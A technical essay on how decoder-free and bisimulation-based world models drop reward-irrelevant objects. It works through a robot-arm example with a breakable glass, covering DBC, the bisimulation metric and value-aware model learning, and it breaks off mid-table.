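# What world models forget: the loss of reward-irrelevant object information in decoder-free and bisimulation-based latent states

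## What does it mean for a world model to lose information about an object?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. A robot can use one to compare several courses of action before carrying any of them out. People use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists learned simulators, video generators, and models that output actions together with predicted images among the things called world models.

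A latent world model turns each camera image into a compact list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. It can do this without generating the future image. Anything missing from the numbers is also missing from every prediction. Training usually aims at a reward, and many objects that don't affect the reward still matter to the people nearby.

### A block, a target and a glass

Suppose a robot arm has to push a block to a target on a table. A drinking glass stands beside the block's path, and a camera films the scene. At every time step the robot receives a reward, a number that scores how well the task is going. Here the reward is minus the distance in metres from the block to the target. If the arm knocks the glass onto the floor while the block travels to the target, the rewards are the same as they would have been with the glass intact.

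The state is the full physical situation at one moment, including the positions and velocities of the arm, the block and the glass. An observation is what the sensors record of the state, in this case a camera image. An action is a command to the motors. The state and action together determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, but the robot receives only observations, not the state itself. The value of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from then on, with rewards discounted by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step into the future.

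The encoder is the network that turns an observation into a latent state, the list of numbers in which the model represents the situation. Many encoders take in several recent images or carry a running memory, because one image rarely contains all the relevant information. The dynamics model takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. Zhu warns against confusing the latent state with the environment's state. The network builds the latent state from observations, and the two are not guaranteed to match one-to-one.

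Some world models also have a decoder, a network that reconstructs the observation from the latent state. A decoder-free model trains without this reconstruction. A probe is a small predictor, separate from the world model, that researchers train afterwards on frozen latent states to test whether a given fact, such as where the glass is, can be predicted from them.

### Planning on predicted reward and value

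The decoder-free system that Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) present in *TD-MPC2* plans entirely in latent states. The encoder converts the current observation into a latent state z₀. The planner draws many candidate action sequences at random and adds some from a learned policy that proposes promising actions. For each candidate, the dynamics model produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted latent states z₁, z₂ and so on, with no new observations along the way. A reward predictor R and a value predictor Q then score the candidate over H steps:

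$$\text{score} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}R(z_h,a_h)+\gamma^{H}Q(z_H,a_H)$$

The planner shifts its random draws towards the sequences that scored well and repeats the round a fixed number of times. Then it executes only the first action and starts again from the next observation.

To apply this formula to the glass, suppose one plan steers the arm around it and leaves the block 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 metres from the target over three steps. Another plan drives straight through the glass and leaves the block at 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 metres. With γ at 0.9, the first plan collects a discounted reward of about −0.56 and the second about −0.48. The second plan also ends with the block closer to the target, so its predicted value should be higher too, and the planner picks it. The planner would make the same choice even if the latent state recorded the glass's position to the millimetre, because the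 score contains only predicted reward and value.

Zhu also describes planners that instead score a rollout by how close its last latent state comes to the latent state of a goal image. If the goal image shows the glass standing, a broken glass can lower the score, provided the latent states still represent the glass. The score can therefore steer such a planner away from breaking the glass only if the latent state represents the glass and the score depends on it. Information loss concerns only the first condition, so a planner can still act as if the glass were not there when the model represents it faithfully but the score does not depend on it.

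### Four ways to lose the glass

A latent state can lack information about an object because the observation never contained it. A robot's arm may hide a glass from the camera, or a single image may show the glass but not whether it is sliding. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tests this case in CartPole, where a simulated cart must swing up a pole and balance it. With three consecutive frames as input, probes on TD-MPC2 recovered velocities with an error of about 11 percent of a baseline in which the correct answers were shuffled. The error was about 10 percent for LeWorldModel (LeWM), a model that trains by predicting its own latent states. With one frame, both errors rose to about 130 percent, worse than the shuffled baseline. Giving the models the true velocities as input cut the errors to between 1 and 2 percent. Changing the training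 objective could not have fixed the one-frame models, because their input did not contain the velocities.

The encoder may discard the glass even when the image shows it plainly. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, trained the same encoder network under different objectives on images of 12 by 12 pixels, in which one corner patch carried a single bit that changed at random from step to step. A linear probe read the bit with accuracy 1.00 after the encoder was trained to reconstruct the image, but only 0.51 after it was trained to predict the next latent state, where guessing gives 0.50. Enlarging the latent state to 1,024 numbers, about seven times the number of pixels, raised accuracy only to 0.558, so lack of room did not cause the loss. Unlike the glass, the bit determined the reward in this experiment. The experiment shows that an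 objective can leave a clearly visible fact out of the latent state, but it was not designed to estimate how often that happens in natural scenes.

A probe computes its answer from the latent state alone. So if the encoder maps an image of an upright glass and an image of the same glass in pieces to the same latent state, every probe, however complex, gives the same answer for both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves this for any function of the latent state and the action.

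Mootz and colleagues also distinguish information that the encoder discarded from information that the observation lacked. If two states produce the same image, every encoder must give them the same latent state. An additional encoder that reads the camera image can therefore recover information that the world model's encoder discarded, but it cannot recover information about a glass hidden behind the arm.

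In practice, however, an encoder rarely gives two different situations exactly the same latent state. Mootz and colleagues note that a neural encoder gives every logged image its own latent state, so they group neighbouring latent states into cells before counting how often safe and unsafe situations fall in the same cell. A real encoder will probably leave some trace of the glass. If that trace is smaller than the errors of the dynamics model, or too faint for a probe to learn from a realistic amount of data, the information about the glass is lost for practical purposes, though not in the strict mathematical sense.

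**The information is present but hard to read.** Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state of CartPole through a nonlinear but invertible function, which destroys no information. A linear probe, which can only weight the numbers and add them up, read the state poorly, while a nonlinear probe read it perfectly. Using only the linear probe would have led to the false conclusion that information was lost, so a failed probe on its own is weak evidence that an encoder dropped something.

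Tangled information is still harder for a model to use. When the same researchers scrambled LeWM's training inputs, again without destroying any information, its planner solved the task with zero or one scrambling layers but failed with two or three. A model could therefore fail to learn how the glass moves even if the glass were recoverable in principle from every latent state.

**An object can be lost during the rollout.** The encoder may capture the glass in z₀, but the dynamics model may lose it by z₁₀, because each prediction is the input to the next and errors build up. *StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on a coloured shape in front of random video backgrounds. Probes tried to recover the shape from the freshly encoded latent state and again after 15 predicted steps. DreamerV3, which trains with a decoder, encoded the shape, but the probes' ability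 to recover it collapsed over the rollout.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured the same kind of drift without testing for any particular fact. They compared the latent state predicted by a rollout with the one the encoder later computed from the real observation, and calculated the share of variance that the prediction explained. On CartPole, ten steps ahead, TD-MPC2 reached 97.4 percent when trained on the simulator's true state and 29.6 percent when trained on images. In a separate test, they kept the encoding perfect and added noise to the dynamics. Probes on the encoded states still scored perfectly, but control got worse. Finding the glass with a probe on an encoded image is therefore little evidence that the rollouts used by the planner still represent it, so a test for the glass has to probe predicted latent states too.

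We can't tell from a broken glass on the floor which of these failures came before it. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose assigning a failure to the earliest stage at which the safety-relevant information was corrupted, and leaving the cause unresolved when researchers cannot identify that stage. For the glass, this means checking the camera image first, then the encoded latent state, then the rollout, and finally the score.

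### Controllable or not, relevant to reward or not

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) classifies the things in a scene that a world model might drop by whether the agent's actions influence them and whether they affect the reward. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards.) In its example, a person wants sunlight in a room. The curtain is controllable and reward-relevant. A bird outside, which the moving curtain scares away, is controllable but reward-irrelevant. The weather is uncontrollable but reward-relevant, and a distant plane is neither controllable nor relevant. The best plan is to open the curtain whatever the bird, the weather and the plane are doing, and the classification treats all three as noise.

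Suppose the state has three parts: x responds to actions and affects the reward, y evolves entirely on its own, and z may respond to everything but influences nothing outside itself. The reward is then a sum, r = r_x + r_y. No action changes y, so r_y adds the same amount to every plan without changing their ranking, and z never enters the reward. An agent that models only x can therefore plan as well as one that models everything. This requires that y not affect x. A sailor cannot control the wind but still has to model it, because it moves the boat.

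Sorted this way, the table scene looks as follows.

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **The arm can influence it** | Block | Glass |
| **The arm cannot influence it** | Lamp, if its light disturbs the sensor that measures the reward | Background video; lamp, if the reward uses the block's true position |

The lamp can belong in either a relevant or an irrelevant cell because relevance depends on how the reward reaches the agent. In a simulated desk environment built by Wang, Du and colleagues, flickering room light is irrelevant. In another of their environments, the brightness of a patch of background video disturbs a sensor from which the simulator calculates the reward, so the background is relevant.

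The glass's category in the table also depends on whether it meets the block. If it stands in the block's way, it changes where the block ends up and so belongs to x with the block. Authors define "relevant" differently. For Wang, Du and colleagues, the weather is relevant although it never changes the best action, while Pendharkar, working with the same two-way grid, uses the word only for features that determine the best action. Researchers still build the grid into new models. *CausalDreamer* (2026) divides the latent state into four groups along these lines, sends the action only to the two controllable groups, and predicts the reward only from the two relevant ones.

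The bird and the glass share a cell, which contains everything the agent can damage without losing reward. Its contents are noise for the purpose of maximising that reward, but people may still care what happens to them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a feature's irrelevance to reward is no evidence that it is irrelevant to safety. The background video is different because the arm cannot harm it. Filtering out moving backgrounds therefore does not show that a method keeps information about glasses, and a benchmark that rewards ignoring every distractor may favour models that lose it.

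### Three training signals

The information an encoder keeps depends on what its training penalises it for leaving out, mainly through three signals. Reward and value prediction penalises the encoder when the model cannot compute present and future reward from the latent state. Bisimulation methods also use reward, placing situations close together when their rewards and futures match. Latent self-prediction penalises the encoder when the model cannot compute the next latent state from the current one and the action. Reconstruction penalises the encoder when a decoder cannot redraw the image from the latent state.

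Real systems combine these signals in different ways. DreamerV3 uses reconstruction and reward prediction. TD-MPC2 has no decoder and combines latent self-prediction with reward and value prediction. LeWM uses latent self-prediction without reward. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal representation for each signal. It proves that a representation that is enough to predict rewards and observations is also enough to predict rewards and its own next latent state, and that one that can predict those is also enough for the optimal values. The reverse does not hold in general, so a representation can be enough for the optimal values and contain no information about a glass.

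## Which features does a bisimulation representation discard, and why?

Bisimulation treats two situations as the same if their present and future rewards are the same, whatever else differs between them. From this definition, we can work out what an ideal bisimulation encoder does with the glass before training any network, though trained networks follow the definition only loosely.

### When two states count as the same

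A bisimulation is a way of sorting states into groups. For any two states s and t in the same group, every action must earn the same reward in both, and every action must lead to each group with the same probability from both:

$$R(s,a)=R(t,a),\qquad P(G\mid s,a)=P(G\mid t,a)\quad\text{for every action }a\text{ and group }G$$

The next states can differ in detail as long as they fall into the same group, whose members again earn the same rewards and move on to the same groups. Two states in one group therefore produce the same distribution of rewards under any sequence of actions.

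Putting every state in its own group also satisfies both conditions, so an encoder can discard the glass but doesn't have to. It discards the glass when it uses the coarsest grouping that satisfies both conditions. If the glass never touches the block, that grouping puts two states together whenever they differ only in the glass.

Exact grouping is brittle. Two states with rewards of −0.200 and −0.201 land in different groups, as if they had nothing in common. In 2004 Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup replaced the groups with a distance, the bisimulation metric:

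$$d(s,t)=\max_a\Big[\,|R(s,a)-R(t,a)|+\gamma\,W\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\Big]$$

W is the Wasserstein or "earth mover" distance between the two distributions of next states. It is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If each action has a single certain outcome, W is the distance d between the two next states. So d appears on both sides of the equation, and because γ is below 1 there is exactly one solution. Two different states are at distance zero when the coarsest bisimulation groups them together.

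The maximum runs over every action, so it is impractical to compute when an action is a list of motor commands with infinitely many settings. In 2020 Pablo Samuel Castro proposed an on-policy metric, which compares only what happens under the agent's current policy, its rule for choosing actions. Most deep-learning methods approximate that metric or a close relative of it, and restricting the comparison to the current policy matters for the glass.

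### The glass, worked by hand

Suppose the block stands 0.20 metres from the target and γ is 0.9. The arm has three actions. Pushing moves the block 0.10 metres closer until it reaches the target, waiting does nothing, and sweeping knocks over the glass without moving the block. The reward is still minus the distance from block to target.

Suppose first that the glass's pieces fall clear of the block's path. Let D be the largest distance between any state with the glass intact and the state with the block in the same place and the glass broken. The two states in each pair have equal rewards, so the reward term is zero. Each action moves the block identically in both, so the next states also differ in the glass at most, and their distance is at most D. The formula then gives D ≤ 0.9 × D, which only D = 0 satisfies, so the states with the intact and broken glass are identical under the metric.

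Now let the shards land on the block's path and jam it at 0.20 metres for good. The distance between the intact and the broken scene follows by working backwards from the target:

- An intact scene with the block on the target earns 0.20 more than the jammed scene at every step, for ever. The distance is 0.20 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.00.
- With the block 0.10 metres away in the intact scene, the rewards differ by 0.10 and pushing leads to the case above. The distance is 0.10 + 0.9 × 2.00 = 1.90.
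- With the block 0.20 metres away in both scenes, the rewards are equal and pushing leads to the 1.90 case. The distance is 0.9 × 1.90 = 1.71.

Neither waiting nor sweeping gives a larger result than pushing, so pushing determines the maximum. The best possible value is −0.29 in the intact scene and −2.00 in the jammed one, a difference that is also 1.71. The metric therefore reflects the lost reward but not the loss of a glass.

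Two variations show how finely graded the metric is. In the first, the glass has just shattered, and its pieces have a one in ten chance of sliding into the block's way during the next step. The earth mover's distance is 0.1 × 1.90, so the bisimulation distance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.90, or about 0.17. In the second, one table holds an intact glass and the other holds none, and sweeping would leave shards that jam the block. Sweeping then leads to the 1.71 case, so the distance is 0.9 × 1.71, or about 1.54. Under the on-policy metric, with a policy that always pushes and never touches the glass, this second distance falls to zero.

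| States compared, block 0.20 m from the target | Metric over all actions | On-policy metric, always pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Glass intact or broken, pieces out of the way | 0 | 0 |
| Glass just shattered, one chance in ten of a jam | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Glass intact or broken, pieces jam the block | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Glass present or absent, sweeping would cause a jam | 1.54 | 0 |

The bottom row is the worrying one because an encoder that fits the on-policy metric perfectly may drop a hazard that the current policy happens to avoid. If the policy later changes, or a planner considers sweeping, the latent state will lack the information needed to predict that sweeping is a bad idea, even judged by reward alone.

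### Deep Bisimulation for Control

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning Without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) turned the bisimulation metric into a training loss for image encoders. The method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), aims to train an encoder so that the distance between two latent states equals the bisimulation distance between the situations they represent.

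The agent encodes an image, acts, and stores the images, action and reward in a memory of past experience. For training it draws a batch from the memory and shuffles a copy of it, so that each experience i gets a random partner j. It then updates three parts in turn. One is the policy, which learns by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that trains a policy alongside a network that estimates value. Another is the dynamics model, which here outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the next latent state. The third is the encoder, whose loss on a pair is

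$$J=\Big(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid \bar z_i,a_i),\hat P(\cdot\mid \bar z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

Here ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two latent states, and P̂ is the dynamics model. W₂ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which has a simple formula for Gaussians. A bar over a latent state means that the loss treats it as fixed, so training adjusts the current distance to fit the predicted one and not the reverse.

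Suppose two images show the block in the same position with equal rewards, but the glass is intact in one and broken in the other. Their latent states are 0.80 apart, and the model predicts next latent states 0.50 apart. With γ = 0.9, the target distance is 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45, so the loss is (0.80 − 0.45)² ≈ 0.12 and the update pulls the two latent states closer. The predicted next states then tend to move closer too, which lowers the next target. Only a later difference in reward can stop the distance from shrinking towards zero.

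Training the value estimate and the dynamics model also updates DBC's encoder, so the bisimulation loss is not the only thing that shapes the latent state. DBC has the encoder and dynamics of a latent world model, but it uses the dynamics only to train the encoder, not to plan. Zhang and colleagues list multi-step planning in the latent space as future work.

They also prove what the compression can cost in reward. Suppose an encoder merges states that lie within a radius ε of each other. In the scaling used for the glass, the optimal value computed from the merged states differs from the true optimal value by at most

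$$|V^*(s)-V^*(\phi(s))|\le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Any error in the learned metric adds to ε. (The paper weights the two terms of the metric by 1 − c and c, which for c = γ only rescales every distance.) The loss of value shrinks to zero as ε does, but the guarantee is weak in realistic settings. DBC's experiments used a γ of 0.99, so with rewards between 0 and 1, values and distances can both reach 100. Guaranteeing a value error below 10 would require the merged groups to have a radius under 0.05. The bound also covers only value, so it doesn't guarantee that the representation keeps any information about the glass.

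### Causal ancestors of the reward

In the theorem most relevant to lost objects, the state is a set of separate variables, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it influences one step later. A variable is a causal ancestor of the reward if a chain of arrows leads from it to the reward. In the table scene, the block's position is an ancestor, as are the arm's position and velocity, because the arm moves the block. The glass is an ancestor only if its condition can change where the block goes.

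Zhang and colleagues prove that changing a variable that isn't a causal ancestor of the reward leaves the bisimulation distance at zero. An encoder that matches the metric exactly therefore can't represent such a variable, however much of the image it fills. They also prove that changing an ancestor can make the distance positive. They conclude from these two results that the representation contains exactly the reward's ancestors, and that it will carry over to any new reward that depends on a subset of them.

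In their example, a representation trained for a robot that walks should also serve for running, since both rewards depend on forward velocity and the factors behind it. It would not serve for picking up objects, because it would ignore those objects as unlikely causal ancestors of the walking reward. The representation would keep an object that could trip the robot because, like the shards in the block's path, that object could affect the reward.

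The conclusion about transfer is stronger than the proof supports. The proof shows that changing an ancestor *can* produce a positive distance, not that every change does. Suppose the training reward were one point for each step the glass stood upright, and the arm couldn't stand it up again. A toppled glass and a shattered one would then earn the same rewards forever, so the distance between them would be zero. A new reward that penalized breaking more than toppling would have the same ancestor, the condition of the glass, but the representation couldn't support it. The representation therefore keeps only ancestors, and only the distinctions within them that affect the training reward.

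A bisimulation representation can keep more features if it is trained on a broader family of rewards. Ordinary bisimulation is defined for a single reward function. In *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022) define a version over pairs of a state and a goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. They prove that the resulting representation is enough for any reward that depends only on the state. If the goals include scenes with the glass standing, the glass affects the reward. The guarantee holds only if those goals are in the training set.

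### The evidence for DBC

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated robots learn to walk, run or spin an object. The backgrounds were plain, filled with drifting coloured circles, or natural videos of people from the Kinetics dataset. They compared DBC with methods including SLAC, which reconstructs images, and DeepMDP, which predicts reward and its own next latent state, training each method from ten random starting points. SLAC generally did best on plain backgrounds. The other methods earned less reward as the backgrounds became more distracting, and DBC did much better than they did on natural video.

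Zhang and colleagues then ran two tests of transfer. An agent trained with drifting circles kept working when natural videos replaced them, and an encoder trained on walking and then frozen let new policies learn to stand and to run. They take this as confirmation of the transfer theorem, but it confirms only the easy half. Standing, walking and running all depend on the posture and speed of one body, and the study did not test whether the walking encoder could be used to find an object on the floor.

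The driving experiment is closer to a task people care about. In CARLA, a driving simulator, a car with five roof cameras covering 300 degrees had to get as far as it could along a highway in 1,000 steps, among 20 other vehicles. The reward increased with metres of progress and decreased with steering and the force of collisions. The results below are averages over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps.

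| | SAC, no added representation loss | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 123.2 m | 106.7 m | 179.0 m |
| Success rate | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |

DBC's final reward was 46.8 percent above that of the next best method, over three random starts. It drove furthest but crashed harder than DeepMDP, which is unsurprising because the reward's collision penalty is only 0.0001 times the impulse. If the crash figures are in newton-seconds, as the penalty assumes, DBC's average crash reduced its reward by 0.27 points, the same as losing 27 centimetres of progress.

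Zhang and colleagues plotted the latent states with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours close together. One cluster contained scenes with an obstacle on the right (a dark wall, a bright car or a truck). They describe the differences between these obstacles as irrelevant to the task and the states as behaviourally equivalent. Under a strict reading of the bisimulation metric this is doubtful, because a truck moves and a wall does not, so the next states differ. The claim is still roughly right with respect to the reward, because the penalty depends on how hard the car hits and not on what it hits, so the reward does not account for a truck having a driver.

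Apart from returns (total rewards), these plots are the paper's evidence about what DBC discards. No one trained a probe to predict supposedly discarded features, such as the background or the type of obstacle, from the latent states. The plots show that scenes with similar values lie near one another, but they can't show that the latent states have lost the difference between a wall and a truck. A small difference in a latent state of 50 numbers can vanish in a two-dimensional plot and still be easy for a probe to read. In a related test, the researchers averaged the images belonging to ten neighbouring points and got a crisp robot on a blurred background. The neighbours therefore shared a posture and had different backgrounds, but their latent states could still contain information about the background.

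### Collapse when rewards are rare

As distances shrink towards zero, the representation can lose the block as well as the glass. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, prove that under the on-policy metric, the distance between any two states is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest difference in reward under the current policy. If the robot is rewarded only when the block reaches the target, and the block never gets there early in training, every recorded reward is zero and so is the bound. An encoder can then minimize its loss by mapping every image to the same point, which discards the glass, the block and the arm and leaves the policy nothing to learn from.

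The opposite failure, explosion, occurs when the learned dynamics model predicts next latent states that are further apart than the current ones. The loss pushes the current states apart to match, which moves the predictions further apart, and the distances keep growing. Exact dynamics would prevent this, but it can happen with a learned model unless something limits the size of the latent states.

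Both failures appeared in experiments. In Cartpole, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong shrank the range of pole angles that earns a reward to 1 percent of normal. DBC's latent states grew very large and it failed, while SAC without bisimulation solved the task. Capping the length of the latent states fixed DBC on this task. On Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill before it earns any reward, the cap alone didn't help. The agent also needed an intrinsic reward, a bonus for reaching states that its dynamics model predicted badly. Plain DBC made no progress on a DeepMind Control task that combined sparse rewards with video backgrounds.

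Their other remedy is inverse dynamics, which trains the encoder so that a small network can predict the agent's action from two successive latent states. This keeps information about what the agent controls, even when no reward has arrived. The encoder need not keep information about the glass, because the arm's motion is enough to reveal the action. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing information an agent treats as unrelated to its task could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations.

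Some of the trouble may come from how the bisimulation metric is defined. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that the usual definition of the reward gap is too loose to distinguish certain situations. They also object to the fixed weights on reward and next-state differences, because the importance of each changes during training and between tasks. They propose a metric over state-action pairs with adaptive weights.

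Recent work on planning has dropped the reward term altogether. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) trains a small encoder on top of a frozen, pretrained image network, and requires only that the distance between two latent states match γ times the distance between their predicted successors. Mapping every input to one point would satisfy this requirement, so a separate loss forces the latent states to vary and, together with the loss for predicting the next latent state, prevents this collapse. Toso and colleagues steer the variation away from what they call slow features, such as backgrounds, that change little over time and have no bearing on control. In a maze and a block-pushing task, the resulting model planned more reliably than its predecessor when the background changed, with a latent state up to ten times smaller. A glass that stands still until something hits it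 resembles a slow feature, but the tests used only changed backgrounds and visual distractors, so whether the representation would keep the glass is an open question.

### Noise that stays in

In practice, these representations also keep information that the theoretical metric would discard. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, prove that the exact metric, with its maximum over all actions, assigns distance zero to any two observations that differ only in irrelevant noise. For the on-policy metric, they prove this only when the policy ignores the noise, which even an optimal policy may not do. In their counterexample, two actions have equal long-run value, but one gives its reward sooner. A policy that chooses the earlier reward when the wallpaper is blue and the later one when it is green is still optimal, but its immediate rewards differ with the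 wallpaper. The distance is therefore positive, which encourages the encoder to represent the wallpaper.

DBC also introduces approximations. It learns from stored actions chosen by an older policy, and it uses a learned dynamics model and a different Wasserstein distance than the theory does. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) tested whether DBC still discards noise, as it should. They ran the DBC code on an agent moving through a flat maze, whose observation consisted of its position and five noise values, and measured how much the latent state varied with each. When the noise was independent at each step, the latent state varied with it far less than with position, as the theory predicts. When the noise changed gradually, so that each value partly predicted the next, the latent state became much more sensitive to it. Bastankhah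 and colleagues attribute this to the dynamics model, which had learned to predict the noise and so predicted different futures for states that differed only in their noise. Consistent with this explanation, the model's predictions varied with the noise in the same pattern as the latent states.

### The large-scale test

Luo and colleagues also ran the broadest test so far of whether bisimulation losses work. They compared DBC and four later metric-based methods with plain SAC and DeepMDP across 370 combinations of task and distraction. In 20 tasks the agent received numerical readings of the robot's state with random noise added, and in 14 it received images with still, moving or noisy backgrounds.

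Besides reward they measured a denoising factor. For each observation they took a partner with the same relevant state and different noise, and another partner drawn at random, and compared the average latent distances:

$$\text{DF}=\frac{\text{distance to random partners}-\text{distance to same-state partners}}{\text{distance to random partners}+\text{distance to same-state partners}}$$

If same-state partners lie 0.2 apart and random ones 0.8, the factor is 0.6. An encoder that removes the noise completely scores 1.

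DBC was consistently the worst of the seven methods. On the walking robot's running task with numerical input, it scored 24 out of a possible 1,000, against 635 for SAC and 761 for SimSR, the best metric-based method on such tasks. Normalising the encoder's output, a common way to keep its values in a steady range, raised DBC to 343 and DeepMDP, which has no metric loss, to 776. The grey-scale video backgrounds common in this line of work were hardly more difficult than plain ones for SAC and DeepMDP. This makes DBC's original results somewhat less impressive, because their comparisons on video backgrounds did not include plain SAC.

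To isolate the effect of the metric loss, the researchers trained a separate encoder on that loss alone while an ordinary SAC agent collected the data. Across six tasks, these encoders filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their own next latent state. Adding the metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no improvement. So when a bisimulation method ignores a background, its other losses may be largely responsible, and they may also affect which features it keeps or drops.

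These results may not apply to the glass. Luo and colleagues define a distraction as noise that evolves independently of the robot's actions, so none of the 370 settings contains an object that the robot can damage.

Another run in Bastankhah and colleagues' maze comes closest to testing the glass example. They first rewarded the agent for approaching a fixed point, so both its x and y coordinates mattered, and then changed the reward to depend on x alone. The agent could still move in the y direction as freely as before, so y was controllable but reward-irrelevant, like the glass. The latent state became much less sensitive to y. The same code had kept gradually changing noise that the agent could not affect, yet it suppressed a coordinate that the agent controlled at every step. This was one small maze, and the researchers measured sensitivity without training a probe, so y may have remained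 readable. Still, the result makes it seem less likely that the imperfections of bisimulation learning would preserve the glass by accident.

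## What may a value-aware model leave out?

Bisimulation defines which situations the encoder may map to the same latent state. Value-aware model learning instead applies to the dynamics model, and counts a wrong prediction as an error only if it changes the expected value. If breaking the glass doesn't reduce the reward, a model trained this way can predict anything about the glass without penalty.

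### Scoring a prediction by its value

The usual way to train a dynamics model is maximum likelihood. The training data consist of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed, and the learner adjusts the model until it gives the observed next states as high a probability as possible. With plenty of data, this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities P* and the model's probabilities P̂:

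$$\text{KL}(P^*\,\|\,\hat P)=\sum_{s'}P^*(s'\mid s,a)\,\log\frac{P^*(s'\mid s,a)}{\hat P(s'\mid s,a)}$$

This formula doesn't include reward or value, so it penalizes a mistake about the glass as much as an equally improbable mistake about the block.

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this is more than a decision-maker needs. A planner that works with values uses the dynamics model to compute the average value of the next state, so their loss compares that average under the model with the average under the true dynamics. Nobody knows the right value function while the model is still training, so the loss takes the worst case over a set F of candidates:

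$$L(\hat P)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)}\left[\sup_{V\in F}\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(P^*(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)V(s')\Big|^2\right]$$

Finding the worst case is hard unless F has a simple form. Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, avoided the search by following value iteration, a standard planning procedure that computes a sequence of value functions V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on. To compute the next function in the sequence, the model only has to average the current one correctly. The iterated loss therefore refits the model in each round k to the current value function, using n recorded transitions:

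$$\hat P_{k+1}=\arg\min_{P}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|V_k(s'_i)-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s_i,a_i)\,V_k(s')\Big|^2$$

A model with a small KL divergence predicts values well, because the value error is at most √(2·KL) times the largest value in F. But a model that predicts values well can still have a large KL divergence. In Farahmand's extreme case, F contains only constant functions, so every model has zero loss, however wrong it is.

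### A model in which the glass never breaks

Suppose the table scene has only two states, glass intact and glass broken, and the block is stuck 0.20 metres from the target in both. The reward is −0.20 at every step, so with γ = 0.9 both states have a value of −2.00. Sweeping the arm always breaks an intact glass, but suppose a model predicts an intact glass after every action.

After a sweep, the true next value and the model's predicted next value are both −2.00, so the value-aware loss is zero. Under maximum likelihood, the same model has an infinite loss because it gives zero probability to breakage, which happens every time. A less extreme model that gives breakage a 1 percent chance has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, and its value-aware loss is still zero.

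The result changes if the shards jam a block that could otherwise reach the target. The values are then −0.29 with the glass intact and −2.00 with it broken, as in the earlier bisimulation example. The model overestimates the next state's value by 1.71, so its loss is 1.71², or about 2.92.

In the harmless case, whether the loss is zero also depends on which functions enter it. Value iteration that starts from the reward never produces a function that depends on the glass, so the iterated loss stays at zero. But if F includes a function worth 1 when the glass is intact and 0 when it is broken, the model that always predicts an intact glass has a worst-case loss of 1, even though the planner would never compute that function. With neural networks, a half-trained value network may respond to the glass anyway, which gives the model a weak, temporary training signal to track it.

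*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a common choice of F, the set of all functions that change no faster than a fixed rate with the distance between states. The worst-case error is then proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted next states. Confusing the intact glass with the broken one therefore adds to the error only if the chosen distance separates the two scenes. The bisimulation metric puts them at distance zero, so the mistake adds nothing.

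### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a definition. It relies on the Bellman update, which takes a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, and computes the expected reward plus γ times the expected v of the next state:

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

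Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if they give the same Bellman update for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱. Each added policy or function adds conditions, so the set of models that are value equivalent to the real environment can shrink but never grow. The true model always belongs to this set, provided the learner can represent it. If Π contains all policies and 𝒱 all functions, only the true model is left.

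The two-state scene with the stuck block shows how the shrinking works. If we take the rewards as known, a model of this scene consists of four numbers, which are the probabilities that the glass is broken one step later for each starting state (intact or broken) and action (wait or sweep).

| Policies to match | Functions to match | Numbers left free | What the model can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
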